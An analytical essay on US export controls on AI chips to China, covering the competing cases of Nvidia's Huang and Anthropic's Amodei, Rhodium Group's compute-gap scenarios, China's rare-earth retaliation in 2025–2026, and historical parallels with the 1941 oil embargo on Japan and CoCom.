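Jensen Huang argues that the United States is better off if China depends on American chips than if it learns to do without them. In his written testimony to the Senate on 3 December, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that America is "best served when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology" and that America should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. In EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026), he argues that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market, while licensed sales would preserve American influence.

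Software is central to China's move to its own chips. Programmers write for Nvidia's chips with Nvidia's own tools, called CUDA, and moving a large project to another company's chips can take months. Each Chinese team that switches has less reason to return to Nvidia. Teams that switch to Huawei also find faults in its software, which helps Huawei improve it and makes its chips more attractive to buyers in other countries.

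Several critics of the controls share his view of their effects. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* says Huawei executives have openly acknowledged that American policy contributed to the company's progress. Foreign Policy In Focus' *The Chip War With China Is Failing* regards the H200 decision as an admission that the earlier ban was too blunt. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* also argues that the controls promoted Chinese self-reliance, but concedes that they "bought time", which is their supporters' main goal.

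Huang has a large financial interest in this argument. At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of "putting America's national security at risk" to raise Nvidia's profits, according to Hendrix. The argument could still be right, but it shares a weakness with Heim and Egan's case for renting. The threat of a cut-off gives Washington its leverage, but it also gives buyers a reason to prepare for one. Beijing seems to have drawn that lesson from Lutnick's remark about addiction. Anthropic cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who badly wanted American chips and dismissed the idea that importing them would slow self-sufficiency. If the executive is right, selling chips to China creates less dependence than Huang expects.

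### Amodei's case for denying

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts more weight on the next few years than on who supplies China in the 2030s. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in early 2025, he predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get millions of chips, he argued, both countries would have such AI, and China might direct more of its talent and money to military uses. If it couldn't, only the United States and its allies would have it for a while, and they might use it to build better AI and make their lead last. He said the goal was to stop China from gaining military dominance, and that China should still have the scientific and medical benefits.

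By June 2026 Amodei wanted democracies to share chips and chip-making equipment among themselves and deny both to adversaries. He writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. On this view, it hardly matters if controls help Huawei by 2032, as long as the important AI systems arrive before then.

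In response to the self-reliance argument, Anthropic's policy paper says there is little evidence that China's own chips will challenge the American lead, and points out that the Big Fund and Made in China 2025 came years before the controls. The controls therefore didn't start the policy, but they may still have changed its pace. The paper also says that the people in China calling controls futile seem to be mainly officials and state media, who want to influence American policy. It overlooks the many American critics who say something similar, though one of them, Nvidia, has its own motive.

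Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it competes with Chinese developers who give away models nearly as good as its own. Amodei seems to have underestimated smuggling. He wrote in 2025 that $10 billion of trade would be hard to hide and that a million chips might be physically difficult to smuggle. If Nanos and colleagues are right about how many chips have reached China, smugglers have since moved about a million. This strengthens his case for enforcement, but it also means that the controls haven't yet had the effect he expected.

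America's large advantage in AI compute does not appear to have given it a decisive lead over China. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts that advantage at about nine to one. The analyst Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts it at about seven to one, yet estimates that American models are only six to nine months ahead. Anthropic blames the narrow gap on smuggling, rented chips and distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. It thinks that closing these routes could extend the lead to between 12 and 24 months. AMAC reports that Tang Jie, the chief scientist of the Chinese developer Zhipu, has said the gap may already be widening because American companies hold many models they have not released.

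### Rhodium's scenarios

In December 2026, Rhodium Group estimated how the two approaches would affect the compute gap, meaning the ratio of compute installed in the United States to compute available to Chinese companies from every source. In the first, President Trump makes a deal that channels Chinese rentals through the big American cloud companies. In the second, the United States strictly polices smuggling and remote access and grants no H200 licences. Rhodium Group ran each scenario with a slow and a fast expansion of Chinese chip production.

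| | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, slow Chinese production | Gap in 2030, fast Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed access through American clouds | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

For every 100 units of American compute in 2027, Chinese companies would have about 14 under managed access and 8 under strict enforcement. For every 100 American units in 2030, they would have 20 or 33 under managed access, and 6 or 20 under strict enforcement.

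Assuming that the American total is the same in both scenarios, fast production adds 13 under managed access and 14 under strict enforcement. The difference is within rounding, so Rhodium Group seems to have given Chinese factories the same range of output whatever Washington does. But Huang and his critics disagree about whether Washington's policy affects that output. He thinks strict controls make fast production more likely.

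Even if he is entirely right, and strict enforcement guarantees fast Chinese production while managed access guarantees slow production, China has 20 in 2030 under either policy. Strict enforcement would leave China with more compute that year only if it pushed production beyond Rhodium Group's optimistic case, which seems unlikely while Chinese factories lack EUV machines. Under strict enforcement, China would also have had much less compute in 2027, when Amodei thinks the lead matters most.

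Huang's argument is stronger on who controls the compute. Under managed access with slow production, about 14 of China's 20 would come from American suppliers, and Washington could withdraw much of that in a crisis. Under strict enforcement with fast production, China would make nearly all of its 20 itself, and its factories would probably still be growing. Someone who expects AI to develop gradually over decades might reasonably prefer that China rely on American suppliers, while someone who expects AI systems to be building their own successors by 2028 would want the gap of 12 in 2027 and worry about the rest later. Rhodium Group similarly traces the dispute to whether self-improving AI would give the leader a decisive advantage.

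Some people who want AI to develop more slowly also argue for strict enforcement. Rhodium Group notes that if the technology is dangerous enough to justify limiting its pace, the United States can safely slow down only if China does too.

Customer checks would be useful in both scenarios, since Rhodium Group regards closing the routes for smuggling and unregulated rental as a precondition for any coherent policy. The checks would admit Chinese customers under managed access and exclude them in the other scenario. But managed access also needs Beijing's consent. Beijing rations H200s in its own data centres, and it might well ration rentals from Microsoft or Amazon too.

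Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two scenarios, partly because concern about Chinese retaliation will keep the United States from committing to either. Chinese companies would keep enough access to train competitive models, while Beijing continued to fund the factories that could eventually make that access unnecessary.

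## Retaliation: rare earths in 2025 and the warnings of November 2026

Washington fears Chinese retaliation largely because of what happened in October 2025. On 9 October, China's commerce ministry announced that foreign companies would need its permission to trade many goods containing Chinese rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets, motors, missiles and chip-making equipment. Ten days earlier, BIS had extended the Entity List to companies owned by those already on it, so exporters had to find out who owned their customers. The ministry soon named the American rule among its grievances, which makes this episode the closest there has been to a test of whether an ownership check can provoke China.

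How serious the episode was depends on what counts as escalation. A protest does not change trade. Matched retaliation imposes a similar cost in the same field. On 14 October 2025, for instance, the United States began charging Chinese shipping companies $50 per net ton to use its ports, and China began charging American ones 400 yuan, or about $56. Escalation goes further than either. In a 2008 RAND study of military conflict, Forrest Morgan and colleagues define it as an increase in a conflict's intensity or scope that crosses a threshold at least one side considers significant. In a trade dispute, that would include a response that costs far more than the original measure, moves to unrelated goods or draws in third countries. Because either side's view of the threshold counts, each can sincerely believe the other escalated first.

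### The ownership rule

Until 29 September 2025, restrictions on a listed company did not cover its legally separate subsidiaries unless the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed them too. In *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), BIS complains that it had to keep publishing new listings as companies created new affiliates. The new rule, usually called the Affiliates Rule, automatically restricted any foreign company at least 50 percent owned by listed companies.

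Exporters had to add stakes together. If one listed company owned 30 percent of a customer and another owned 25 percent, the total was 55 percent and the customer was off limits without a licence. Restrictions also passed down a chain of companies. Suppose a listed company owned 60 percent of a holding company, which owned 50 percent of a factory. The rule covered the holding company and therefore the factory too, although the listed company's own share of the factory was only

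60% × 50% = 30%

BIS gave exporters an "affirmative duty" to determine who owned their customers, and could hold them liable even if they did not know that a listed company owned the customer. An exporter that knew of a listed owner but not the size of its stake had to determine the percentage, apply for a licence or find an exemption. A large minority stake or shared board members called for further checks. These duties went well beyond BIS's older "Know Your Customer" guidance.

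The agency had taken the 50 percent test from Treasury sanctions and argued that many exporters already had the software to apply it. It conceded that the government's searchable list of restricted companies would no longer be complete.

In *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said the agency was "closing the loopholes". From an exporter's perspective, the rule partly did that, but it could also cut off a Chinese subsidiary overnight from American parts it had been buying lawfully. BIS later estimated that suspending the rule for a year would mean 245 fewer licence applications. That figure is a poor measure of the rule's reach, because most exporters would drop a customer sooner than apply for a licence that officials usually refuse. China's commerce ministry said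 the rule affected thousands of Chinese companies.

### China's notices of 9 October

The ministry issued six notices, which CMS's *China tightens export controls on rare earths* calls a "major escalation" of China's export controls. The notices covered rare-earth technology and equipment, lithium batteries, graphite and very hard industrial materials. They also added five rare earths (holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium), according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. China had restricted seven others in April, bringing the total to 12 of the 17 rare earths.

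On the same day, the ministry put 14 organisations on its Unreliable Entity List, barring them from trade with China. One was TechInsights, the Canadian firm that had found TSMC's processors inside Huawei's chips. Firms that take chips apart do some of the checking that export controls depend on, so this listing was also a warning to private investigators.

The most important text was Notice 61, which applied Chinese law to trade between other countries. It covered magnets and sputtering targets, the metal discs that chip factories use to coat wafers. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), an English translation with a summary, explains that the notice could apply to foreign-made goods, notably parts and devices for chips and AI, if they contained even trace amounts of certain Chinese rare earths. The threshold was 0.1 percent of the product's value. A $500 batch of magnets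 made in Japan would need a Chinese licence to be shipped to Germany if it contained 50 cents' worth of listed Chinese material.

Jones Day (2025) points out how closely the Chinese rules follow American ones:

| | American rule | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign goods with controlled content | Usually 25 percent of value, with no minimum for some items | 0.1 percent of value |
| Foreign goods made with controlled technology | Foreign direct product rule | The same idea, for rare-earth mining, refining, magnet-making and recycling |
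| Companies that listed ones own | 50 percent or more | 50 percent or more |

China could enforce such a low threshold only because it dominates the industry. The International Energy Agency estimates that China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths for magnets and makes more than 90 percent of the strongest magnets. A manufacturer that refused to apply for a Chinese licence would have had few other suppliers.

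The ministry said it would generally refuse licences for foreign military users. It would decide case by case on materials for advanced processors and memory, for the equipment used to make them, and for AI research with potential military uses. In effect, Beijing was claiming some control over the production of the chips that Washington was trying to keep from China. A refusal could have interrupted TSMC's production of Nvidia's chips, though factories hold stocks of the materials and need only small quantities.

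Some controls on technology began at once, but Mayer Brown (2025) lists 8 November as the start date for many others and 1 December for those on foreign-made goods. Presidents Trump and Xi were due to meet in South Korea at the end of October. The notice on foreign-made goods, which worried foreign governments most, would take effect a month after the meeting, which left China time to give it up in a deal.

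### The tariff threat and the truce

On 10 October Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods from 1 November and export controls on "any and all critical software". He also questioned whether there was any reason to meet Xi. American share prices had their biggest one-day fall in six months. Negotiators reached an outline deal in Malaysia two weeks later, and the presidents met in Busan on 30 October.

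The United States agreed to suspend the ownership rule and its port fees for a year, and to halve a 20 percent tariff it had imposed over fentanyl. China agreed to suspend the October notices for a year, buy American soybeans and issue general licences for rare earths and several other minerals. Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* presents the American and Chinese suspensions together. Paul, Weiss, another law firm, cites a White House fact sheet that describes the American suspension as part of the deal.

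Beijing did well out of this exchange. Most of its October controls had not started, and their extension to foreign goods never took effect, while the American rule had been in force for six weeks. The seven rare earths that China had restricted in April still needed licences, so Beijing kept a working system for slowing supplies. Washington gave up a rule that BIS had called necessary for national security, and got back roughly the access it had before October.

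Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025), the old restrictions would return automatically on 10 November 2026 unless the agency acted again. The National Law Review reads that wording as a sign that the rule might remain a bargaining tool. Such uncertainty is a poor basis for customer checks, because companies have to pay for ownership data and train staff without knowing whether the checks will be required next year.

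### Did the ownership rule cause the controls?

Beijing gave two explanations for the rare-earth controls. On 9 October, the ministry said that foreign organisations had passed Chinese rare earths to military users and that it wanted to stop this. On 12 October, after Trump's tariff threat, a spokesperson complained that the United States had introduced a series of restrictions in the three weeks or so since trade talks in Madrid, including the 50 percent ownership rule and the port fees. The ownership rule had clearly angered Beijing, which condemned it as soon as BIS issued it and promised to take necessary measures, but Beijing had not previously cited it to explain the controls. The 12 October explanation is weaker evidence of motive than that first protest, because by then China needed to show that the United States had started the quarrel.

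China probably did not design its response from scratch after the rule came out. BIS announced the rule no earlier than the evening of 29 September, Beijing time. Chinese offices were open on the 30th and then closed until 9 October for a national holiday. Officials could have worked through the holiday, but six notices with technical specifications for batteries, magnets and refining equipment would normally take months to prepare. The ministry also said it had told some foreign governments about the controls in advance.

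China's 2020 export-control law already allowed penalties against foreigners, and regulations that took effect in December 2024 let the ministry control goods made abroad. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, identifies Notice 61 as the first practical use of Article 49 of those regulations. White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* also notes that the law already permitted such controls.

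But Beijing could have prepared its notices in advance and still issued them in response to the BIS rule. BIS had also prepared early. The docket number on its rule suggests that the text was in the system by 9 May, and Bloomberg reported the plan at the end of that month. Beijing may have drafted its notices partly in case Washington went ahead. Its drafters could also have added the ownership test quickly at the end, and that clause is the most likely to have been copied directly from the BIS rule.

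Several other disputes were under way. BIS had put 23 Chinese organisations on the Entity List on 12 September, just before the Madrid talks, and added more on 8 October. The port fees were due to start on 14 October. Whatever BIS did, China also had a reason to acquire something it could concede at the coming summit.

The Nexperia affair resulted more directly from the rule. Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes simple chips for cars, belongs to Wingtech, a Chinese company that BIS had listed in December 2024. The ownership rule therefore restricted Nexperia at once. On 30 September the Dutch government took powers over the company's decisions, and on 4 October China blocked exports from its Chinese factory. Carmakers soon ran short of parts. The Dutch minister denied acting for Washington, but court papers showed that American officials had said in June that Nexperia would probably have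 to replace its Chinese chief executive to get an exemption. China imposed its ban in response to the Dutch action, so the American rule was at most an indirect cause.

The ownership rule probably influenced when Beijing published its notices, and perhaps one of their clauses. It probably did not give Beijing the idea of controlling foreign trade in rare earths, or most of the text. Even the timing and the clause are hard to attribute to customer checks themselves. The ministry objected that thousands of companies had lost access to American goods, and a rule that only required exporters to record a customer's owners would not have cut off any of them.

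### December 2024 and April 2025

Two earlier exchanges suggest how China responds to US export controls that don't include an ownership rule. On 2 December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory and more chip-making equipment, and added 140 organisations to the Entity List. The next day China's commerce ministry issued Notice 46, which banned sales of goods with military uses to American military users. The notice also banned, in principle, all exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and required stricter reviews of graphite sales.

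China had responded in much the same field, since gallium and germanium go into chips and infrared sensors. The US Geological Survey had estimated that a complete Chinese ban on the two metals could cost the American economy $3.4 billion, a small fraction of one percent of its output. China's ban, like American controls, was partly evaded. Reuters found that the United States imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico between December 2024 and April 2025, almost as much as in the previous three years combined, and some of it had come from China. The October 2025 complaint about circumvention therefore had some basis, although it concerned rare earths.

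In April 2025 the dispute was about tariffs. On 2 April Trump announced a 34 percent tariff on Chinese goods. Two days later China announced a 34 percent tariff on American goods, required licences to export the seven rare earths, and barred exports of dual-use goods, meaning civilian goods with military uses, to 16 American organisations. The licence requirement applied to every destination, so European and Japanese manufacturers also had to wait. Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week in May because it lacked rare-earth magnets.

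Washington then held back exports of chip-design software, jet-engine parts and ethane, a gas used to make plastics, until China sped up its licences. By early July both sides had eased their restrictions. Beijing had learned within three months that restricting rare earths could make Washington withdraw an export control. That lesson explains what Beijing did in October more simply than anger about shareholdings does.

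### The deadline of November 2026

The suspensions lasted longer than a year. Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, and CNA's *Five takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi in Washington* (2026) reports that the United States obtained only a short extension of the truce. On 5 November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), which keeps the ownership rule on hold until 10 January 2027. BIS gives no reason in the document beyond its legal authority to act.

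On 9 November, one day before its own suspension would have expired, China extended it to the same date, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Global Trade Alert's *China* entry on Notice 61 now gives 11 January 2027 as its starting date. The commerce ministry also extended its pause on the bans against the 16 American organisations. Its statement, published on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 as *商务部：暂停实施2025年第21号公告的相关措施2个月* (2026), says this carries out what the two sides agreed in their eighth round of trade talks. Exporters still have to apply for a licence to supply those organisations.

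The matching dates show that the two governments treat the measures as a pair. They do not show that one measure caused the other, because negotiators can trade the removal of any two measures that the sides want lifted. The extension is short, so each side can restore a serious restriction within weeks by letting the extension lapse.

### China's answer to the remote-access rule

Six days after China extended the pause, BIS announced the rule that requires licences for large rentals of AI chips to Chinese companies. Rhodium Group calls it the agency's biggest technology control of Trump's second term. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

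The commerce ministry responded on 17 November by accusing the United States of abusing export controls and departing from what the two presidents had agreed, and it asked for talks. It promised countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), the foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and long-arm jurisdiction, meaning one country's attempt to apply its laws abroad. The charge of long-arm jurisdiction fits the rule's effect on a Malaysian data centre fairly well, but it also fits China's own Notice 61, which had been suspended but not withdrawn.

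The ministry set neither a deadline nor a clear condition. On a literal reading, the United States was going its own way within two days, when the rule BIS had already issued took effect. A looser reading gives Beijing several later occasions to decide that the condition has been met, because the comment period and the grace period for existing rentals both run into 2027.

Trump and Xi were friendly in Shenzhen, where Trump told Xi that while the two of them were in charge "we are never going to have a problem". Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) describes a meeting of about an hour that left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. The two presidents expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) cites analysts who thought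 that Trump had gained little from three summits in a year. If they are right, Xi was in a strong position that a new round of mineral controls would have put at risk.

Beijing's next move on minerals was a concession. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that on 24 November China extended the suspension of some controls on dual-use exports to the United States until 27 January. The Chinese text, 新华网's *商务部：《关于加强相关两用物项对美国出口管制的公告》第二款暂停实施* (2026), identifies the suspended part as the second paragraph of Notice 46, which covers gallium, germanium and antimony. The suspension did not cover the ban on sales to American military users. The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) describes the extension as an effort to avoid escalation after the summit.

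The ministry dated its notice 23 November, the day BIS filed the Megaspeed listing, which included an Alibaba subsidiary. So Beijing extended the suspension a week after threatening countermeasures, and published the extension after another American measure against a Chinese company. It could have let the suspension lapse on 27 November and blamed Washington.

China seems to have announced no countermeasure against the remote-access rule by early December. It may have retaliated quietly, because the April 2025 licensing system lets officials delay magnet shipments without giving a reason. In 2025, however, American manufacturers complained about such delays within weeks, so a serious slowdown would probably become public again.

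This restraint fits poorly with the claim that tighter customer checks provoke China in proportion to their effect. The remote-access rule could deprive Chinese companies of up to a third of their compute, which seems worse for China's AI industry than six weeks of the ownership rule. Yet China issued the rare-earth notices after the ownership rule, and has so far responded to the remote-access rule with only two statements. One reason may be that the lost compute is abroad, while Beijing has been steering companies towards Chinese chips at home. The truce probably matters more. In October 2025 Beijing had a summit to prepare for and few concessions to offer. In November 2026 its suspended controls were already due to return automatically in January, so it had little to gain by adding new ones.

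Beijing may also have expected Washington to soften the rule. In 2025 the United States suspended the ownership rule after six weeks, and BIS can decide how many licences to grant under the new rule. If Chinese companies get most of the licences they ask for, Beijing will have little to retaliate against.

### Sorting the exchanges

| American step | Chinese response | Days between | Type of response |
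|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and equipment controls, December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | 1 | Matched retaliation |
| 34 percent tariff, April 2025 | 34 percent tariff | 2 | Matched retaliation |
| The same tariff | Licences for seven rare earths, for all countries | 2 | Escalation |
| Ownership rule, September 2025 | Rare-earth notices, including foreign-made goods | 10 | Escalation |
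| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Threat of countermeasures, charge of coercion | 2 | Protest |

Even if Beijing was sincerely responding to the ownership rule, its October 2025 notices are the clearest case of escalation because they would have affected manufacturers in countries that had no part in that rule. Trump's threat of a 100 percent tariff also escalated the dispute by extending it from technology and minerals to all Chinese goods.

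By the same standard, the ownership rule was itself an escalation. During a truce, it extended restrictions to thousands of companies, some of them in third countries, such as Nexperia. BIS regarded this as better enforcement of existing restrictions, but for a subsidiary that lost its supplies, the effect would have been almost the same as that of a new restriction. The remote-access rule also reaches into third countries, and China's response to it was milder than the rule itself.

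The December 2024 ban is harder to classify. It targeted one country and stayed close to the chip industry, but the ministry also threatened to punish anyone in any country who passed the minerals on to American buyers. The antimony shipments suggest that China did little to enforce that clause at first, so matched retaliation still seems the better description.

The last row of the table could change early in 2027. The rare-earth and ownership suspensions both end on 10 January, and the one on gallium, germanium and antimony ends on 27 January. The tariff truce is also due to end that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs*). If the mineral ban returned then, Beijing could present it as the countermeasure it promised in November, but the cause could instead be a failure to agree on tariffs or soybeans.

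## Do embargoes provoke aggression? Japan in 1941, the Soviet bloc and Taiwan

So far China has answered American controls with tariffs and controls of its own. A more serious worry is that cutting off a rival could make it more willing to use force. The usual example is Japan, which attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, about four months after the United States stopped selling it oil.

### Copeland's theory of trade expectations

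In *When Trade Leads to War* (2022), the political scientist Dale Copeland accepts the common argument that trade keeps the peace because war would destroy it, but only for countries that expect the trade to last. Trade makes a country richer and stronger, but also dependent on foreigners who could stop trading with it. If its leaders come to expect this, they foresee a long decline and may decide to seize what they need while they still can.

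Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose trade is worth 10 a year to a country, losing it would cost 30 because whole industries rely on it, and the country's leaders see a 90 percent chance that it will continue. The expected value of peace is

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6

If they come to think the chance is only 50 percent, the value falls to

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 30 = −10

Leaders who value war at −7 would keep the peace in the first case and fight in the second, even though nobody has yet cut off any trade. A country half as dependent, with 5 to gain and 15 to lose, would value peace at −5 in the second case and so would not fight. Dependence is therefore most dangerous when combined with a credible threat to cut off trade. This is a problem for anyone who wants China to rely on American chips so that Washington can withdraw them in a crisis.

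Monteiro and Debs (2018) reach a similar result in *An Economic Theory of War*. A strong state that fears a weaker one's growth may try to hold it back, and the weaker state may then prefer war even if it is still rising. They think the risk of war is greater when institutions do little to restrain the strong state and when the weaker state has a small sphere of influence.

Copeland tested his theory on about 40 conflicts among major powers in a 2015 book. Gartzke, a political scientist who reviewed it, found the evidence impressive but the theory and method ambiguous. Expectations about trade are also hard to observe, and a historian who already knows that a war broke out can usually find a minister who was pessimistic about trade beforehand.

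### The oil embargo of 1941

Japan had very little oil of its own. The United States supplied 73 percent of the oil Japan needed in 1938, according to an estimate cited in *1941년 미국의 대일 자산 동결 조치에서 실질적 대일 금수 조치까지* (Ahn, 2024), a Korean study of how the embargo came about.

The United States began in July 1940 by restricting exports of aviation petrol of 87 octane or more, which left Japan free to buy lower grades. American exports of ordinary petrol to Japan then rose to five times their 1939 average. Chinese companies later did much the same when they bought chips that Nvidia had designed to fall below American limits.

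American officials understood the risk of going further. Two government studies in the spring of 1941 concluded that Japan had enough oil for about two years of war, and that if imports stopped, its only option would be to take the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia. At a cabinet meeting on 18 July, President Roosevelt opposed a cut-off for the same reason. But Japan was about to occupy southern Indochina, then a French colony, and on 25 July the United States announced a freeze on Japanese assets. Japanese importers now needed one permit to ship oil and another to pay for it.

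The freeze became an unannounced embargo. On 1 August the US government set a quota that would have allowed some sales, but a committee led by Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state, controlled the payments and ignored or refused applications. By 16 August, officials had licensed $180,000 of the $2.1 million of oil that Japanese buyers had requested, and the committee was blocking payment even for that. When the Japanese ambassador complained on 28 August, Roosevelt replied that sales within the quota could go ahead, but no sales followed.

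Historians disagree about whether Roosevelt intended a full oil embargo. According to Ahn, both standard accounts hold that he wanted some oil to keep flowing. Irvine Anderson attributed the embargo to a "bureaucratic tangle", while Jonathan Utley blamed Acheson for acting on his own. Ahn argues instead that Roosevelt and his Secretary of State, Cordell Hull, tacitly approved it. Roosevelt had told the cabinet that officials could change the policy from day to day, and he received a report that the committee was holding up applications. Lehmann (2009) goes further, calling the embargo purposeful and tracing it to American policy since the end of the First World War.

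Ahn's account seems more convincing than the view that the embargo was an accident, because a president who feared a war over oil had months to correct the mistake. The episode also shows how much a policy depends on the officials who issue permits. BIS could likewise set the real policy through its case-by-case review of chip rentals, and Beijing would learn it only from the approvals.

Friar Musings' *Unintended Consequences* (2026), a blog post on the embargo, estimates that Japan's oil reserves would have lasted 18 to 24 months, or less if the fighting spread. At that rate, Japan would have used 4 to 6 percent of its reserves each month and about a fifth by the time it attacked. According to JACAR, a Japanese state archive, the War Minister was already urging students to save fuel in September. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reports that to get the embargo lifted, Japan would have had to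 withdraw from Indochina and China and leave its alliance with Germany and Italy.

Record (2009) argues in *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* that these terms left Japan to choose between economic suffocation and giving up its empire on the mainland. Japan's leaders decided to take South-East Asia's oil instead, and attacked Pearl Harbor mainly to protect that campaign. Record concludes that the embargo was meant to deter Japan but provoked it.

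But Record also calls Japanese aggression the root cause of the war. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, and it decided to move into southern Indochina before the freeze, so the embargo explains the timing of the attack much better than it explains Japan's expansion. He thinks Japan's ambitions and its alliance with Germany probably made war with the United States inevitable by the end of 1941.

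Copeland would trace the cause further back. He argues that Britain, France and the United States were closing their markets in the 1930s, and that Japan expanded to protect its trade. In his account, this expansion made Japan look more aggressive and gave the other powers new grounds for restrictions. The argument is plausible, but it depends on whether Japan's leaders would have held back if markets had stayed open, and they had other reasons for wanting an empire.

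Some American officials expected the embargo only to gain time. Ahn reports that in a memorandum of 31 July, U.S. State Department officials said Japan was unlikely to react at once and that the goal was to give the United States, Britain and the Netherlands time to prepare. The three countries had about four months before Japan attacked. Supporters of chip controls also want to gain time, so they need to ask how China might use the same period.

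### Where chips differ from oil

| | Oil for Japan, 1941 | AI chips for China, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Almost none for ships and aircraft | Slower Chinese chips, older Nvidia chips and more efficient software |
| Stocks | Ships and aircraft burn them | Chips keep working for years |
| Speed of effect | The fleet stops in about two years | Computing continues, but falls further behind |
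| Partial access | Almost none after August | Smuggling, licensed H200s and smaller rentals |
| Value of conquest | An army can capture oil fields and work them | Captured chip factories would still need foreign machines and software |

After a year without imports, Japan would have had half its oil or less, whereas a Chinese company that couldn't import chips for a year would still have nearly all the chips it started with. Its American rivals would have faster ones, but Chinese officials have no reason to expect their data centres to shut down by a particular month, as Japanese admirals could expect their ships to run out of fuel.

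In Copeland's theory, expected decline is enough to provoke aggression, even if supplies aren't cut off completely. If Chinese leaders thought that AI would settle the balance of power within two years, they might see a widening gap with the United States much as Tokyo saw its shrinking oil reserves. They can wait for Huawei to catch up if they think of AI as a useful technology that will spread over decades.

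Another difference is that Washington asked Japan to give up an empire, which Japan's leaders thought humiliating, but has attached no comparable demand to the chip controls. Beijing can therefore live with the controls without publicly backing down, but it also can't end them by changing its behaviour.

### CoCom and the Soviet Union

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, is a closer match for chip controls. Through it, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study comparing CoCom with today's controls, lists computers, software, telecommunications equipment, machine tools and power equipment among the restricted goods. CoCom was not based on a treaty. Its members met in Paris to agree on lists, and each government enforced them itself.

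Nobody knows how much the embargo slowed the Soviet Union. In 1978 the US Defense Department's head of export controls estimated that restrictions on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The department later calculated that Soviet spies and buyers had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. The two figures for the 1970s differ so much that neither is very reliable.

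By the early 1980s about 1,000 KGB agents were working to steal foreign technology, but Soviet factories often used it badly. The managers of one chemical plant made British exporters rewrite the instruction to open a valve so that it told workers to use both hands and turn the valve three times. *Hard Then, Harder Now* concludes that the Soviet economic system held the country back more than the embargo did, and warns that Chinese companies are much better at learning from the technology they obtain.

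CoCom also caused quarrels among allies. Members asked for thousands of exceptions a year during the 1970s, and Washington angered them by applying its own rules to their companies. The Warsaw Pact countries accounted for at most 10 percent of members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

The best-known breach involved submarine propellers. In April 1981 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, supplied a Soviet trade organisation with four milling machines for $17.4 million, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). Each could cut along nine axes at once, and CoCom barred exports of machines that could use three or more. The company told the Japanese trade ministry that they were a simpler two-axis model for civilian use. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian company, supplied the computer controls and labelled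 them spare parts. Both governments approved the exports. The machines went to a Leningrad shipyard, which used them to make quieter propellers. Four more followed in 1983, disguised as drilling machines.

There are two accounts of how the sales came to light, and in both the lie was found by someone other than a licensing officer. In one, an employee of the small Japanese trading company that arranged the deal tried to blackmail his colleagues and then informed CoCom. In the other, the US Defense Department noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and traced the change to the sales.

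Japan banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, which cost the company an estimated $100 million or more, nearly six times the price of the first four machines. But Toshiba was one of many sellers. In October 1987 the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* reported that French, British, Italian and West German companies had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years. Toshiba had at first refused to sell, then changed its mind when it learned French companies were supplying similar equipment.

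A customer check would have added little, because everyone knew the machines were going to the Soviet Union. The governments needed someone to inspect the machines before they left, as independent laboratories must now do with H200s bound for China.

There is little sign that CoCom made Moscow more aggressive. Controls and Soviet aggression rose together partly because Washington often tightened controls in response to Soviet conduct, including the invasion of Afghanistan and the crisis in Poland. *Hard Then, Harder Now* draws its main lessons about growing control lists, evasion and disputes between allies, and does not include greater Soviet aggression among the harms.

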